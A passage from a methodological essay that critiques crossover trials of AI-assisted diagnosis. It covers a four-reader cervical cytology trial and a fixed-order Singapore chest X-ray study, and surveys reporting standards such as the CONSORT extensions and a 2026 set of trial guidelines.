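| Sensitivity (abnormal slides flagged) | 71.3% | 85.7% | 14.3 points (7.6 to 21.1) |
| Specificity (normal slides passed) | 85.1% | 86.5% | 1.4 points (−1.0 to 3.8) |
| Median reading time | 175 seconds | 31 seconds | 144 seconds less |

The researchers randomised slides rather than people. Half the slides were read first with AI and half first by microscope, and each was read the other way after a four-week washout. Each condition therefore had half its readings in each period, so a steady practice effect cancels out. The task sets are not a problem either, because both conditions used the same slides.

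The four-week washout was meant to make the cytopathologists forget the slides, and the researchers also shuffled them. If the cytopathologists still recognised a few, the true gain in sensitivity would be slightly larger than 14.3 points. Four weeks would not clear habits formed while using the system. Inexperienced staff might learn from it what abnormal cells look like and then find more of them by microscope, which would also make the measured gain too small. Or they might grow careless at the microscope, which would make it too large.

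The analysis probably had no terms for period, slide or cytopathologist, because a simple comparison of two percentages reproduces both published intervals almost exactly if there were about 280 abnormal slides and 1,640 normal ones and each reading counts as independent. With equal halves, the only serious omission is the term for cytopathologist. On the same assumptions, the cytopathologists missed about 80 abnormal slides by microscope and 40 with AI.

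The 1,920 slides are those that remained after the researchers excluded others. A laboratory thinking of buying the system should ask how many slides the system could not process, since someone will have to read those by microscope.

Xue and colleagues had set a margin for each main outcome. For sensitivity, they required a gain of more than 5 points, which is stricter than an ordinary superiority test, and the lower limit of 7.6 meets that requirement. For specificity, they accepted a loss of up to 5 points. This margin is generous, because among 1,000 women with normal slides it would allow 199 false alarms, compared with 149 for the microscope. But the lower limit of the interval corresponds to only 10 extra false alarms, so the result would also have passed with a margin of 2 points. Readers who doubt when the researchers chose the margins can compare the dated versions of the trial's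 registry entry (ChiCTR2300078722) with the date of the first reading.

The seventh question reveals the main weakness in the time result. One condition used a microscope and the other used a digitised slide with AI, so the saving of 144 seconds is the combined effect of digitisation and AI. Reading time also leaves out the work of scanning. A third condition, with digitised slides and no AI, would have shown how much the AI contributed. The result applies directly to a laboratory that still uses microscopes, but one that already reads on screen may save less time.

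The system working alone had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 84.0%. It flagged more of the abnormal slides than the people it was helping, who must have rejected or overlooked some of its correct findings. However, the reference standard was an expert panel's opinion, not biopsy, so these scores may be too high if the system learned from experts who judge cells as the panel does.

### What four people can support

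The trial is good evidence that these four cytopathologists found more abnormal slides with the system, but a sample of four is weak evidence about inexperienced cytopathologists in general.

Suppose the true gain in sensitivity varies between such people with a standard deviation of 5 points. The choice of people then contributes a standard error of 5/√4 = 2.5 points. The published interval implies 3.44 points from the slides, so the two together make

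√(2.5² + 3.44²) = 4.25 points

If each person contributes one average gain, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from about 1 to 28 points. The system would still outperform the microscope, but the researchers could no longer claim a gain of more than 5 points. The specificity result could also change. If the difference in specificity varied between people with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lower limit would fall to about −6, beyond the margin.

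These spreads are invented, and the real ones may be smaller. The simplest remedy is to publish each person's results separately. Four gains between 12 and 16 points would be much more convincing than gains of 2, 5, 20 and 30. But even a unanimous result is limited evidence with so few people, because if the system made no difference to anyone, all four would still change in the same direction about one time in eight.

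A larger group of readers reduces this uncertainty. Xue (2025), in *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis*, had 108 cytopathologists of varying expertise read 1,620 slides in a four-way crossover that compared unassisted reading with three ways of using AI. With 108 people, a spread of 5 points contributes a standard error of about 0.5 points. This group also includes experienced staff, who may gain less because they miss fewer abnormal cells without AI.

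### Eight radiologists in one fixed order

A study from a Singapore hospital has twice as many people and a larger apparent effect, but it fails on the first question. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes a "single-sequence crossover design". Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, in the order the images arrived. After a four-week washout, they reported the same images with one AI feature that sorted them by urgency and another that drafted findings for the radiologist to accept or reject.

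| Outcome | Unaided, first | With AI, second |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to write a report | 2 minutes | 32 seconds |
| The same, for images the AI classed as normal | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Mean time from start of session to finished report | 876 minutes | 82 minutes |

All the radiologists read the images first without AI and then with it, so no model can separate the effect of AI from the effect of period. Everything that changed between the sessions counts as an effect of AI. By the second session, the radiologists had already seen every image, attended training and had a month to get used to the new system. Any memory of the images can only help the AI results. Ordinary practice is a smaller worry, since the radiologists had been reading chest X-rays for 9 to 24 years.

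Readers would have to remember a great deal about the cases to report them in 73% less time, so the AI system probably did save time. The size of the saving is less clear, partly because the two sessions were timed differently. The hospital's image archive timed the unaided reports, apparently in whole minutes, while the AI platform timed the assisted ones to the second. If the archive rounded to the nearest minute, the unaided median could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, and the saving anywhere from 65% to 79%.

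The fall in the average time until a report was ready, from 876 minutes to 82, is much harder to attribute to AI. An even split gives each radiologist about 132 images. Without AI, at three minutes per image, reading them without a break would take 6.6 hours, and the average report would be ready after a little over three hours, compared with the reported 14.6. With AI, at one minute per image, the average would be 66 minutes, which is close to the reported figure. The unaided session therefore seems to have included long stretches of other work or waiting, which is consistent with radiologists doing it as part of their normal routine. Liew and colleagues warn against treating this measure as the time a patient waits.

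The difference in reporting time between critical and normal images does not depend on the order of the sessions, because it appears within the AI-assisted session. In that session, the median time to a report was 19 minutes for critical images and 64 minutes for normal ones. Without AI, the two times were about equal. The sorting evidently moved critical images to the front of the queue, though there were only 28 of them, and the AI itself had classified them as critical.

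The researchers set no margin for accuracy because they did not measure it. They present the fact that radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases as a sign that the radiologists were still thinking for themselves. But the radiologists added a finding that the AI had missed in only 3.1% of cases. Perhaps the AI missed very little, or perhaps radiologists who spent 12 seconds on a "normal" image had stopped looking for missed findings. The researchers could investigate this with data they already have, since the same radiologists had reported the same images unaided. They could list every finding that appears in the unaided report but not in the AI-assisted one, and ask an independent panel which report was right.

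Having four of the eight radiologists start with AI would have improved the trial without requiring extra readings. Timing both sessions with the same software would have helped almost as much.

### What the reporting standards require

Researchers can follow a reporting standard and still run a weak trial, but good reporting at least lets other people find the weakness. Liew and colleagues followed SPIRIT-AI, a standard for the protocols of AI trials, and gave the exact versions of both programs, 3.1.5.0 and 1.4.6. That answers half of the seventh question and none of the first.

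*Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials*, a 2009 review, found that researchers reported crossover trials in widely differing ways, and called for minimum standards. Work on extending the CONSORT reporting guideline to these trials had begun in 2002, but Dwan and colleagues published the extension only in 2019. Kamioka and Tsutani (2020), in *「CONSORTクロスオーバーExtension」の紹介と解説*, a commentary for Japanese researchers, blame the delay on the statistical complexity of the design. The extension changes 14 of CONSORT's 25 items. Researchers have to justify the choice of a crossover, describe the periods and any washout, discuss carryover, and count participants separately for each sequence and period.

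The 2025 extension by McKenzie and colleagues covers trials in which whole teams or sites switch. It requires researchers to state the estimand, explain how they allowed for period effects, and say whether the same people take part in every period. Its rule on dropouts is too loose, because researchers may report losses by condition alone. If five human-only batches are missing, a total by condition does not show whether analysts failed to start or refused to go back to working by hand. The extension excludes designs in which everyone crosses in the same direction, as the radiologists did.

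CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard from 2020, adds 14 items for clinical trials of AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, they cover the algorithm's version, the origin of its training data, its update policy and how people interact with it. Xue and colleagues reported their trial under this standard.

*Principles and Guidelines*, published in 2026, sets out 33 guidelines for trials in any field. One is to give the human-only condition the same interface with the AI features disabled, which neither the cervical trial nor the X-ray study did. Another is to use P < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 as the threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, and to describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong". Direct replications and very large preregistered trials may use a less strict threshold. For the 24 analysts, the 0.005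 threshold would raise the number needed for a 90% chance of detecting a 10-minute saving from about 16 to about 25.

The stricter threshold is a reasonable defence against chance findings in a young field. Under it, Gallifant and colleagues' improvement in accuracy would count only as suggestive, since the interval for the increase in odds began at 1%. But the threshold does not protect against bias. The X-ray study in Singapore meets it easily, with P < 0.001. So does the gain among the students who judged knee X-rays, at P = 0.002, although that gain depended on whose labels the researchers used.

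None of these standards was written for a claim of equivalence in a crossover trial of an AI tool. A researcher who wants to make one has to combine several:

| Standard | Order and washout | Margin | Version of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover extension (2019) | Yes | No | No |
| Cluster crossover extension (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| Non-inferiority and equivalence extension (2012) | No | Yes | No |
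| CONSORT-AI (2020) | No | No | Yes |
| The 33 guidelines (2026) | Only as a check on task order | In part | Yes |

Researchers following the 33 guidelines state in the abstract whether the trial tests superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, and decide in advance how large a difference matters in practice. They should also consider equivalence tests when they expect little or no effect. But the guidelines do not mention crossovers or explain how the threshold of 0.005 applies to an equivalence test. If each of the two one-sided tests has to meet it, researchers need a 99% interval inside the margins instead of a 90% one. For the analysts' summaries, the 99% interval runs from −5.6 to 3.6 points, so a trial that showed equivalence within 5 points under the usual rule would no longer show it. Researchers would need about 40 analysts instead of 24 to show equivalence, even if the true difference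 were zero.

Combining the standards also leaves out how carryover and the margin interact. A report could meet every item on both without stating how much carryover would overturn the conclusion. The 90% interval for the summaries begins at −3.8, which is 1.2 points inside the margin of −5. Carryover biases the estimate by half its size, so the claim of equivalence fails if using the tool lowers people's later unaided scores by 2.4 points or more. Someone who manages the analysts can judge whether a loss that large is likely.
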